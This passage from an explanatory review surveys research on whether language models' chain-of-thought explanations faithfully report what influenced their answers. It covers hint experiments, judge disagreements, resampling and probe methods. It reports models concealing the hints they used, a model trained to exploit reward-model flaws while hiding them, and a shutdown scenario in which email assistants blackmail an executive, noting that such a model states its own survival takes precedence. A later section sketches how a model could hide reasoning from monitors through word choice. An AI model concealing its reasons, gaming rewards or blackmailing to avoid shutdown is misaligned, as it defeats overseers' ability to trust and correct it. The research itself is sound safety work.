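where p₀ and p₁ are the rates without and with the hint. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the experiment detects a real rise of this size four times in five. For a rise from 10% to 20%, n = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 runs per condition. A jump from 25% to 75% needs only about 12.

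Most studies instead run each of several hundred questions once per condition. That can show that a hint changes answers on average, but not which answers it changed, because answers also vary randomly between runs. Setting the model to always pick the most probable token should remove this variation, but researchers who tried this in 2026 with DeepSeek-R1 through a commercial provider still got varying outputs. Chance matters most when the hint is right, because a model may solve the problem on its second attempt without using the hint. When the same researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 questions it had got wrong a second time, without any hint, it got about 31% right.

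### Hints in reasoning models

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions with added hints. The hints, some right and some wrong, included a Stanford professor's opinion, fake metadata containing the answer, and a message telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

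Explanations that left out the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Explanations also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions.

Anthropic also trained models with rewards for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most set-ups they mentioned the hint in under 2% of their explanations. The quiz questions didn't require written reasoning, and Anthropic notes that harder tasks might force models to write out more of their real reasoning.

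### Measurements from 2026

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 exam and graduate-level science questions, using hints that all pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relation to model size.

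R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the judge may have used a broader standard.

A fourth reason may be that he used only wrong hints. The researchers who had trouble getting consistent outputs from R1 repeated Anthropic's test on thirty models, ten of them Claude models. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that some newer Claude models followed hints too rarely for the test to be useful, but all thirty models still followed them. The models followed right hints more often than wrong ones, but all thirty acknowledged wrong hints more often. The median gap in acknowledgment was 34 percentage points. It fell to 19 when the researchers dropped questions that the model sometimes got right without a hint, so part of the gap came from models changing their answers by chance.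 There were also few right hints to count, because a right hint counts only on a question the model would otherwise get wrong.

A plausible explanation for the remaining gap is that a right answer usually has a good argument for it, so the model can write a complete solution without mentioning the hint. When the hint is wrong, the model may have little else to cite. If so, experiments that use only wrong hints overstate how often models mention hints in general.

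OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints. But the researchers could see only summaries of the models' reasoning, which may have left out mentions. Young found a similar difference between models' reasoning and their final responses. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. He interprets this as suppression, though final responses are much shorter and typically leave out most of the reasoning.

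*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* reports a much lower mention rate of 20.7% across 11 models, but it counts every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint. There is little reason for a model to discuss a wrong hint when it works out the right answer, so this figure isn't comparable with the others. Asked afterward whether they had noticed any hints, the models said yes 99.4% of the time, which the study takes as evidence that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. These answers are weak evidence because the question was leading, and models told to look for hints reported finding one in 68.2% of control trials that contained none.

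### What counts as a mention

With thousands of explanations to check, researchers usually leave the decision to a program or to another language model acting as a judge. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 explanations:

- a search for telltale phrases, such as "the professor suggested", gave an overall rate of 74.4%;
- the same search, with a panel of three language models judging the explanations it didn't catch, gave 82.6%;
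- Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The second and third methods disagreed far more about some hints than others.

| Hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is C | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata lists C as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
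| The automatic grader expects C | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone found C by unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor hint, 883 of 2,034 explanations passed the first test and failed the second, while 2 did the reverse. In nearly all of these cases, the explanation refers to the professor but, in Claude's judgement, doesn't rely on him. The choice of judge can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the phrase search and panel but seventh according to Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third.

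The 2026 rerun of Anthropic's test includes a case that was hard to judge. R1 answered a question about contract law after seeing metadata that gave the answer as B. Its reasoning applied the relevant legal rule, which supported B, but also noted the metadata and concluded that it should go along with it. Claude 3 Opus judged that the answer depended on the metadata, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged that it didn't. Across all of R1's explanations, Claude 3 Opus found far fewer acknowledgements than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its rate was close to Anthropic's original figure. The choice of judge may therefore account for much of the apparent difference between the studies.

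A judge who sees only the text can't determine whether the answer depended on the hint. Comparing the two runs provides evidence of that, while the judge decides what the text reports. If an explanation mentions the professor's opinion but argues for his answer on other grounds, the reader learns that the prompt contained the opinion, but not that it made a difference. A study would be more useful if it reported both how often explanations mention the hint and how often they say it affected the answer, rather than only one of these rates.

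### Questions asked both ways round

Hints are artificial, and models might treat them differently from the influences in ordinary prompts. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unstated causes without planting hints. For example, they asked models whether Lota, Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York (it doesn't), and separately whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota (it does). If a model regularly answers yes to both, something other than the areas is affecting its answers.

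They wrote 7,400 such pairs and ran each question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- the model leaned towards yes, or towards no, across the whole group of similar questions;
- the question with lower accuracy was the one on which that leaning gives the wrong answer.

Ten runs per question are enough to detect differences this large, but not most small ones. In one pair, about the release dates of two films, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes 25 out of 25 times with the films in one order and 23 out of 25 times with the order reversed. In its explanations, it gave different release dates for one of the films to fit the answer, and further checks showed that it had not learned the real date. In other pairs, the facts stayed the same but the standard changed. For example, a model might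 use the area of the "city proper" when arguing that a city is smaller and a wider area when arguing that it is larger.

An early version of the paper reported that between 3% and 20% of pairs were unfaithful, depending on the model. Those rates are provisional, and many of the pairs were ambiguous. The rates also don't show whether the explanation determines the answer or the answer determines the explanation. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that models often arrive at yes or no first and then write an argument to fit, and they found that the models' internal states before the reasoning began partly encoded which answer they leaned toward. But they acknowledge that changing the wording might change which facts a model recalls, and that those facts might then produce the answer. In that case the explanation would determine the answer, but a reader who saw only one of the two explanations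 still wouldn't know that the wording had determined which date appeared in it.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that failing to mention the hint doesn't necessarily make an explanation unfaithful. Their title is a reply to a paper by Barez and colleagues, who estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret models. Barez and colleagues argue that this trust is misplaced.

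Zaman and Srivastava count the omission as incompleteness, as with e₁ in the shop example. Many parts of the network contribute to an answer, and a single line of text can't report them all, but what it does include may be accurate. Such an explanation fails the hint test, yet one that mentions a hint the model didn't use can pass. The two researchers think this rewards explanations that match what experimenters expect. They also worry that developers will train models to mention hints rather than to describe their decisions accurately.

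The researchers tested three small models on three sets of questions, and repeated part of the work with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. The hints were a professor's opinion, metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. By the usual test, the small models did not acknowledge the hint in at least 80% of the answers they switched.

To separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness, they generated 128 explanations per question. They reasoned that if a model omits the hint only because it is compressing its account, some of the other explanations should include it. If n explanations lead to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one mention is

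1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, this came close to 0.9 at 16 explanations for gemma-3-4b-it, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With metadata or black squares, it barely rose for the small models.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because even a rare event becomes likely with enough attempts. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would make the curves rise similarly for every hint. But the starting rates differed enough to make one curve steep and the other nearly flat. In single runs, gemma-3-4b-it's explanations mentioned the professor for 17% to 20% of switched answers and the metadata for fewer than 1%.

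The automatic judge also performed poorly on 100 explanations that the researchers labelled by hand. Only 36% of the explanations it flagged as acknowledging the hint actually did so, and it flagged only 31% of all the explanations that acknowledged the hint. Its accuracy was 80%, lower than the 84% that the error counts imply for a judge that never flagged anything.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that false alarms matter little for most of their analysis, which concerns explanations the judge didn't flag. Their tests with filler text and unlearning gave similar results when they kept only explanations containing no words from the hint. But false alarms matter more when a single flag among 16 explanations counts as a success. The judge wrongly flagged about 11% of the explanations that didn't acknowledge the hint. At that rate, if the errors were independent, they alone would produce at least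 one flag in 16 more than 80% of the time. The flat curves for the other hints show that the judge didn't make errors at that rate everywhere, but its errors may explain some of the rise with the professor hint.

Their measurements of direct and indirect effects are more convincing. They made these measurements by applying the swapping method from the shop example to explanations that contained no words from the hint.

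- With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Which effect was larger varied. For gemma-3-4b-it it was the direct effect on two of the sets, and for Llama-3-8B the indirect effect on two.
- With metadata, which states the answer outright, the direct effect was usually larger.
- With black squares, the indirect effect was usually larger.
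- For Qwen3-32B with metadata, the indirect effect was negative, so the explanation it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

Two explanations can both omit the professor and still argue for opposite answers, as e₁ and e₂ do, and the indirect effects show that such differences help to change the answer. These results count against an inference in an earlier post. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* infers that the explanation in Turpin's experiment stays roughly constant while the answer changes, because none of the explanations mention the hint. It therefore describes the experiment as a test that rejects the simple chain from question to explanation to answer.

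An unmentioned hint can therefore affect the answer through the explanation, so a low mention rate doesn't show that the explanation had no effect. The reader still can't see the hint's role, however. Lack of space may not be why the hint is left out, since Anthropic found that explanations that didn't mention the hint were longer. Zaman and Srivastava say that their method can't distinguish a shortened account of a single process from a full account of one of several processes, with the hint acting through another.

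### Hints that take work to use

A model can read "the answer is C" and use it without writing anything down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes some clues that a model has to work out. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple choice, so a model could hardly guess them, and a right answer had to come from the clue.

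One of the 131 clues was a programmer's note giving the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. METR measured how well each model could solve each clue without writing any reasoning. A clue counted as requiring a chain of thought if the model gave the right solution a probability of 1% or less. For three hints copied from Anthropic's tests, the probability was 99% or more.

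In 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue. Under this relaxed definition, an explanation that shows the working counts as faithful even if it misstates where the working came from. In an invented example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7. When METR required the text to mention the clue, models often failed even on complex clues. A model that has to write out a calculation can therefore still leave out its reason for doing it.

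METR also tested whether OpenAI's o3 could tell that a model had used a clue when it saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written reasoning, so an explanation can show that a model used a clue without mentioning it.

This seems to depend on the kind of question. The clues came with problems that the model couldn't solve, while the comparison runs used problems it had sometimes solved, so an answer without a valid derivation was a strong sign of a clue. The shop question has no derivation to look for, and a good argument exists for either answer. Rarity would also be a problem in practice, because if only one answer in a hundred came from a clue, only about 21% of the detector's flags would be correct. Models also usually ignored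 many of the clues, so METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make them comply, and it acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) repeats, on 11 newer models, a related experiment by Emmons and colleagues. Simple hints raised the rate at which models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, by between 3 percentage points (gpt-oss-120b) and 38 (GPT-5.5). With hints that required arithmetic on letters of the alphabet, the increase was at most 5 points, and models that followed such a hint usually worked it out in their text. The experiment can't show whether the other models were unable to solve the hint or chose not to use it.

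Following hints and concealing them were different tendencies. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but concealed them at an average rate, while GPT-5.5 concealed them most often but followed them only moderately. Models also differed in when they needed written reasoning. Most of them couldn't multiply multi-digit numbers without writing out the steps, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could. As models improve, fewer hints will require them to write out their working. In these tests, models often did so even when they didn't need to, but Dhoot and Hao caution that training against a monitor could remove this habit.

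### Causes nobody thought to vary

Zaman and Srivastava describe the hint test as measuring "verbalized sensitivity to a known intervention". The method's main limit is that it tests only known interventions. Removing the professor's opinion from the prompt can show whether that opinion affected the answer, but not whether other details did. Paired questions avoid planting a hint, but someone still had to suspect that the order of the two items mattered. The AI agent that Karvonen and colleagues used to edit prompts widens the search, but it too can only find causes among the edits it tries.

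The number of runs needed grows quickly. Suppose the owner's prompt contains 20 details, and she wants to find any that doubles the chance, from 10% to 20%, that the model advises cutting prices. Testing them one at a time takes about 200 runs for each altered prompt and 200 for the original, or 4,200 in all. With a 5% risk of a false alarm on each test, she should expect about one irrelevant detail to look like a cause. If some details matter only in combination, there are 2²⁰ versions of the prompt to consider, more than a million.

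Even testing every version of the input wouldn't reveal a disposition in the model's weights that affects all versions equally, such as a general preference for arguments about prices.

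## How an unstated cause shapes the explanation

Running a prompt with and without a hint can show that the hint changed the answer, but not how it affected the explanation leading to that answer. There are two main accounts of how this happens. In one, the model first selects an answer and then writes an explanation that leads to it. In the other, the hint slightly changes many small choices in the explanation, such as which fact to mention next, and together these choices lead to the hinted answer.

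The probability of an explanation is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, so a hint's effects on the sentences multiply. If a hint makes each of 20 sentences 1.15 times as likely, it makes the whole explanation 1.15²⁰ ≈ 16 times as likely. A hint that makes one sentence 16 times as likely and doesn't change the other 19 has the same overall effect. A careful reader might notice that one sentence, but when the effect is spread across all 20, there may be no suspicious sentence to find.

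### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A clear example of the first account comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave it a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. In the prompt, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote a step-by-step solution in which the cosine was 0.8, and arrived at 4.

To find out where the 0.8 came from, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which maps how features inside the model influence one another and the next token. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to go with a recognisable concept. In the graph, features for the suggested answer, 4, combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5 to produce 0.8. The model had in effect divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as a cosine.

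Two checks supported this reading. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4 ÷ 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the explanation consistently ended at the new answer. On a similar problem that needed only the square root of 64, the model always calculated 8, whatever the user suggested.

Claude 3.5 Haiku probably couldn't compute the cosine. On a similar problem with no suggested answer, the researchers found no sign that it had calculated the number it wrote. It would have made up a number anyway, and the suggested answer determined which one.

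The method captures only part of the model's computation, and the researchers chose prompts where they already had a clear guess about the result. The graph also doesn't show why the model used the user's answer. It covers only one number in the text, so it doesn't show that the model had settled on 4 before it began writing.

### Many small choices

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found evidence for the second account. They gave R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice exam questions, each with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each one, they picked by hand an explanation that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then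 carried out what they call transplant resampling:

1. Cut the explanation after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on to the end.
2. Move each shortened text into a prompt with the same question but no hint.
3. Have the model continue from there 100 times, and count how often it gives the hinted answer.

This applies the swapping method from the shop example one sentence at a time. For instance, if the model gives the hinted answer in 10% of runs from a blank start and in 30% after the first eight sentences, those sentences account for 20 percentage points.

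The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence causing most of the increase. The sentences were also plausible enough that the model, now without the hint, didn't immediately reconsider. Across all the explanations, the word "Wait", which this model often writes when it reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. Less reconsidering may not fully explain the hint's effect, however, since earlier tests on the same model found no evidence that interference with error correction did.

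Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", meaning reasoning that is genuine but biased. They point out that hints usually fail to change a model's answer, which would be odd if the model simply adopted the hinted answer and argued for it. This argument is reasonable for hints in general, but weaker for the minority of cases in which the hint does change the answer.

Small changes can add up quickly. Suppose an explanation involves 20 independent choices, and at each one the model has a 5% chance of writing a sentence that favours the professor's answer. The hint raises that chance to 10%.

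| Favourable sentences in the explanation | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 64% | 88% |
| At least two | 26% | 61% |
| At least three | 8% | 32% |

The values in the first row are 1 − 0.95²⁰ and 1 − 0.9²⁰. If one such sentence is enough to decide the answer, the hint makes that outcome about 1.4 times as likely. If three are needed, the hint makes it about four times as likely. In a real explanation the choices aren't independent, because a sentence that favours an answer makes others like it more likely. The effect could therefore grow faster.

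The explanation would give a reader little evidence of a hint. A reader who first puts the probability of a hint at 50% and then counts exactly two favourable sentences should raise it to only 60%, even if she knows both rates.

### Early, late or gradual

Turpin remarked in 2023 that decisive errors often came near the end of an explanation, which seems at odds with a gradual build-up. But his experiments used older models, whose explanations were much shorter than those of a reasoning model. In an explanation of a few sentences, the end may be the first place where the model has to choose between the options.

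The gradual rise is also easy to overinterpret. Macar and colleagues chose explanations that ended in the hinted answer, and the average curve for such explanations would rise even without a hint. Suppose the model gives answer B in 10% of runs without a hint. Halfway through, B has an 18% chance in half of the runs and a 2% chance in the other half. Nine in ten of the runs that end in B come from the first group, so the average chance of B in these runs has already risen from 10% to 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 2% = 16.4% by the halfway point, and it will keep rising.

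The transplant experiment establishes that the text carries much of the hint's influence. If the hint had acted only by the direct route, moving the text to a prompt without the hint would have barely changed the rate. But the gradual shape may partly reflect how this model normally reaches an answer. To isolate the hint's contribution, researchers would need to compare these explanations with ones that reached the same wrong answers without a hint.

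Comparing token probabilities with and without the hint provides some of the missing evidence. In tests on the same model, the sentences that most increased the rate of the hinted answer tended to be the ones the hint had made more likely. The researchers suspected that the typical change in probability was small, say from 10% to 15%, but said in 2025 that they had not checked this systematically.

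Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) repeated the transplant experiment in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, using the same model and two kinds of misleading sentence. One kind only asserted that a wrong option was correct, while the other gave a made-up clinical claim supporting one. They took 20 explanations of each kind that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the added sentence, cut them every four sentences, and had the model continue 30 times from each cut.

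With the made-up evidence, the chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% when the explanation was 35% complete. With the bare assertion, it typically reached 50% when the explanation was 72% complete. A likely reason is that a clinical claim can influence how the model reads the case from the start, while a bare answer gives it nothing to reason from until it compares the options.

Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that they had no comparison explanations written without a misleading sentence, so the late rise after a bare assertion might be the normal pattern. The difference between the two kinds is more informative, because they selected both in the same way. It suggests that the timing depends on the kind of hint. If so, Turpin's remark and the finding of a gradual rise could both be right.

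### Reading the model's internal states

If a model settles on an answer first, that answer should be detectable inside the model before it writes anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of this in three models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. They asked each question without a hint, then with a hint pointing to each option in turn. They counted a response as "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, and discarded explanations that mentioned the hint.

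They then trained probes, small programs that predict something about a model from its internal states. From the state just before the first word of the explanation, the probes predicted which responses would be motivated with an AUC of 65% to 82%. AUC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen motivated case a higher score than a randomly chosen other case, so guessing would give 50%.

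This result fits the first account, but it doesn't show that the models had already decided. They always picked the most probable token, so the prompt fixed the explanation and answer in advance. Even if a model reached its answer through many small steps, a good enough probe could predict that answer from the start. The probe might also detect uncertainty in the model about the question, which would make its answer easier to change.

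Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. For Qwen3-8B on exam questions with an expert's hint, a probe on one of the middle layers was 99% accurate at the start of the explanation. Accuracy fell towards the 25% expected from guessing midway through the explanation, then rose to 95% near the end. The high accuracy at the start is unsurprising, since the model had just read the hint. The fall is evidence that the model doesn't represent the hinted answer at every word. The hint may still have mattered throughout, because the model can attend to the prompt at any point.

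The rise at the end suggests that the model returns to the hint when it is about to answer. Two of the three models carried this information at the end even when they then rejected the hint. The model may therefore be comparing its conclusion with the hint, which would provide the direct route that Zaman and Srivastava measured.

Probes of the model's internal states at the end of the explanation were better than GPT-5-nano at separating answers that depended on the hint from answers the model would have given anyway. GPT-5-nano was given the hint, the explanation and the answer, but not the internal states. Those states therefore contain information that GPT-5-nano didn't get from the text, though it is a small language model and a stronger one might have done better. The probes also needed thousands of training questions with known hints, and Mirtaheri and Belkin did not test whether the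 features the probes detect cause the behaviour.

Barez and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off. Probes take little compute but mostly reveal correlations. Methods that trace causes in detail, such as attribution graphs, are hard to apply to large models and long explanations. Most of these methods also examine one token at a time, while a step of reasoning usually spans many.

### Names on a résumé

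Macar and colleagues also studied an influence like one that might arise in ordinary use. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, keeping the résumé the same but changing the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender when explaining such decisions.

The researchers chose eight prompts on which the model's answer varied between runs, and generated 500 explanations for each résumé and name. They restarted each explanation once from every sentence, grouped similar sentences, and measured how much each kind of sentence changed the candidate's chance of an interview. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified greatly reduced that chance. Even mentioning that the candidate was bilingual often reduced it, because being bilingual was irrelevant to the job.

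The researchers compared explanations for Black women and white men and found that the name affected which of these sentences appeared. The differences in frequency correlated modestly (0.25) with the sentences' effects on the decision. In a related analysis, a candidate's ethnicity and gender affected how often the model called them "too senior for a mid-level role", and whether it then pointed out the value of seniority.

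A separate regression estimated that the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. This figure probably overstates how much the stated considerations contributed. Unlike the earlier measurements, the regression didn't involve restarting the explanations, so it can't separate sentences that change the decision from sentences that only report it. Macar and colleagues note that "Therefore, the answer is no" comes before a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own, because the preceding text has already determined the decision. Any sentences like that in the regression would have added to the 77.5%.

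A rejected candidate who was told she was too senior would find that reason normal, and it might well have affected the decision. Someone could see how her name affected the decision only by comparing many explanations across different names.

### A stated motive with little effect

The text can also state a motive that has little influence on what the model does. Macar and colleagues tested this with a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that it will be wiped at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and some of their explanations include lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

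The researchers took 20 explanations that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. For each sentence, they had the model generate 100 continuations starting just before it. A model often repeats an idea a few sentences later, so they kept cutting and restarting until the idea stayed out of the text. They compared the model's responses with and without the idea, sorting them into six types that ranged from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

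They measured the difference using KL divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln [P(a) / Q(a)].

Here P(a) is the probability of response a without the idea, Q(a) is its probability with the idea, and the sum runs over all types of response. The divergence is 0 if removing the idea changes nothing. For statements about self-preservation, it was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were two possible responses, each at 50%, this would correspond to a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points. These statements were also the easiest kind to keep out of the text. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email that made clear the affair would come out, had a larger effect.

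So the stated motive seems to have contributed little to the blackmail. But deleting the sentence about survival doesn't remove whatever led the model to write it. A tendency towards self-preservation in the weights could still have led the model to identify the affair as leverage and form a plan. Macar and colleagues say their result isn't definitive evidence about whether self-preservation is involved, since they examined only the text.

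In a related test, they inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other explanations had little effect, but similar sentences that the model had generated at that point in the text had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating blackmail. Experiments that insert handwritten sentences, including some described earlier, may therefore underestimate how much an explanation matters. A hint works through sentences the model writes itself, which are the more influential kind.

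### Why causes go unstated

Turpin expects models to omit causes from their explanations partly because training doesn't reward reporting them, and partly because the human explanations that models learn from leave causes out. These reasons explain why a model might not mention a hint, but they can't be used to predict when it will.

A third and better explanation is that models learn to write text that helps them reach correct answers, and mentioning a hint often doesn't help. Writing "23 − 20 = 3" gives the model a result it can use in the next step, and writing down a fact makes it easier to combine with others. But a hint like the professor's opinion is already in the prompt, so repeating it adds nothing. Mentioning a hint can help when a model restates a long prompt, or when it is about to change its answer and needs a reason, and reasoning models do often mention hints at those points.

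The medical study fits this explanation. In their final responses, the three models Linzmayer and Elhadad tested left out the bare assertion ("the answer is C") 73% to 93% of the time, but left out the made-up clinical evidence only 10% to 54% of the time. Unlike the assertion, the evidence can serve as a premise in an argument. The scoring rules probably account for part of the gap, because a response that used the made-up claim as a premise counted as disclosing it, even if it didn't indicate that the claim came from the added sentence. METR's finding also fits, since models wrote out their working for complicated clues but often failed to mention the clues.

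Barez and colleagues add that a language model may reach an answer by several routes at once, while a written explanation proceeds one step at a time and so usually presents only one of them. To solve 24 ÷ 3, a model may simultaneously recall the answer, recognise it from the multiplication table for 8 and carry out the division. Barez and colleagues note that the evidence comes mostly from smaller models. Using several routes at once helps to explain why an account of arithmetic is incomplete, but not why a model leaves out the professor's opinion, which would take only a few words to mention.

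How to fix an omission depends on its cause. If models leave out hints because mentioning them is useless, then making it useful or rewarding it should help. But if a model has no internal access to what influenced it, a reward might only teach it to mention whatever looks like a hint.

### Causes in the weights

So far the unstated cause has been in the prompt, where a suspicious reader could find it. Training can also create a cause that readers can't identify from the prompt. In preliminary tests in 2025, researchers trained a model to answer "B" whenever a question contained the word "government". The model then wrote explanations that justified B. A reader would see the word but have no reason to think it mattered.

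The influence can also be present in every conversation. Researchers at Anthropic studied a model trained on made-up documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models favoured recipes with chocolate and poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then also exploited others that this further training had not covered.

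The researchers found an internal feature that represented these flaws. It was active in all 100 short chats they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format, so a hint experiment would have missed it. When they suppressed a group of related features, the chance that the model would begin an extra verse about its poem fell from about 48% to 12%.

The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. Features related to the reward-model flaws contributed to this answer, but other pathways that are active in recipes generally contributed more. Training seems to have instilled the habit both directly and through the more general aim of exploiting the flaws. The model wrote no explanation before these answers, so the study doesn't show how such an aim would affect a chain of thought. The researchers also knew about the hidden aim from the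 start, which made it much easier to find.

### How much can happen without being written

A more reassuring argument is that hidden influences can bias a model's reasoning, but the model can't carry out elaborate plans in secret. A model produces each token in a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers. To nudge an explanation towards a hidden goal, it must recognise within that pass that a particular sentence would help. If working this out takes more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write some of them down, where a reader can see them. Macar and colleagues make the related point that in complex scenarios a model may have to state its goals and conclusions to reason further.

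The limit applies to the number of steps that can build on one another, not to the total amount of hidden computation. Each layer can use the results of lower layers at earlier positions in the text. A longer text therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel, but the longest chain of unwritten steps still has only about as many steps as the model has layers. Lanham and colleagues' experiment with rows of dots suggests that the model they tested made little use of this extra parallel computation.

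One of the argument's weaknesses is that a model can already divide 4 by 5 to invent a cosine within a forward pass. Better models can do more computation in a pass, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did in Dhoot and Hao's multiplication tests.

A model can also write down a step without stating its purpose. It could list an executive's meetings as part of an ordinary summary and later use the list for blackmail. In principle, it could also store information in its choice of words. Twenty choices between two equally good phrasings can carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million possibilities, and a reader would see only normal prose. Training can produce something similar, as the codes in select-predict models show, although Lanham and colleagues found no sign of it in their model when they used a paraphrasing test.

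Training can also reduce how much a model has to work out during a conversation. The model that answered "Chocolate" didn't need to work out that a reward model would score the answer highly, because training had already made the answer likely. The limit on what a model can compute in a forward pass doesn't restrict what its weights already contain.

The argument is therefore strongest for plans that depend on details of a new situation, such as who has the keycard to the server room and when the chief executive's flight lands. It is weak for the bias in the résumé study, which only requires a name to make the words "too senior" a little more likely.

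## Ways to reduce or reveal the hidden reason

Turpin proposed two ways to deal with the hidden reason. One is to make explanations depend less on irrelevant context, so there is less to hide. The other is to get the model to write down what influenced it. In 2023 he was more optimistic about the first, because he suspected models have only a limited ability to identify the causes of their own behaviour.

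Both proposals concern p(e | x), the probability that the prompt produces a given explanation. (Jia and colleagues' training methods, which weaken the direct route, target the other term, p(y | x, e).) In the shop example, the professor's opinion raises the chance of e₁, the argument for cutting prices, from 0.3 to 0.8. If each approach worked perfectly, the model would respond to the hinted prompt as follows:

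| | No remedy | Less dependence on the hint | Hint moved into the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arguing for price cuts | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Chance of recommending price cuts | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Text reports the professor's influence | No | No, because there is none | Yes |

With the first approach, the owner gets the advice she would have got without the hint. With the second, she still gets the biased advice, but she can see the bias and allow for it.

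### Answering the parts of a question separately

A hint can't bias a piece of reasoning if the model doesn't see the hint while writing it. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used this idea with a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. Asked whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, the model would proceed in three stages:

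1. It reads the question and writes simpler ones, here asking when each band formed.
2. It answers each simpler question in a separate context that doesn't contain the original question. The answers are 1996 and 2004. If a later question depends on an earlier answer, the model fills in that answer and repeats this stage.
3. It reads the original question again, together with the list of simpler questions and answers, and gives its final answer.

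The list is the stated explanation. If none of the simpler questions q₁, …, qₙ depends on an earlier answer, the probability of the list is

p(e | x) = p(q₁, …, qₙ | x) · p(a₁ | q₁) · … · p(aₙ | qₙ).

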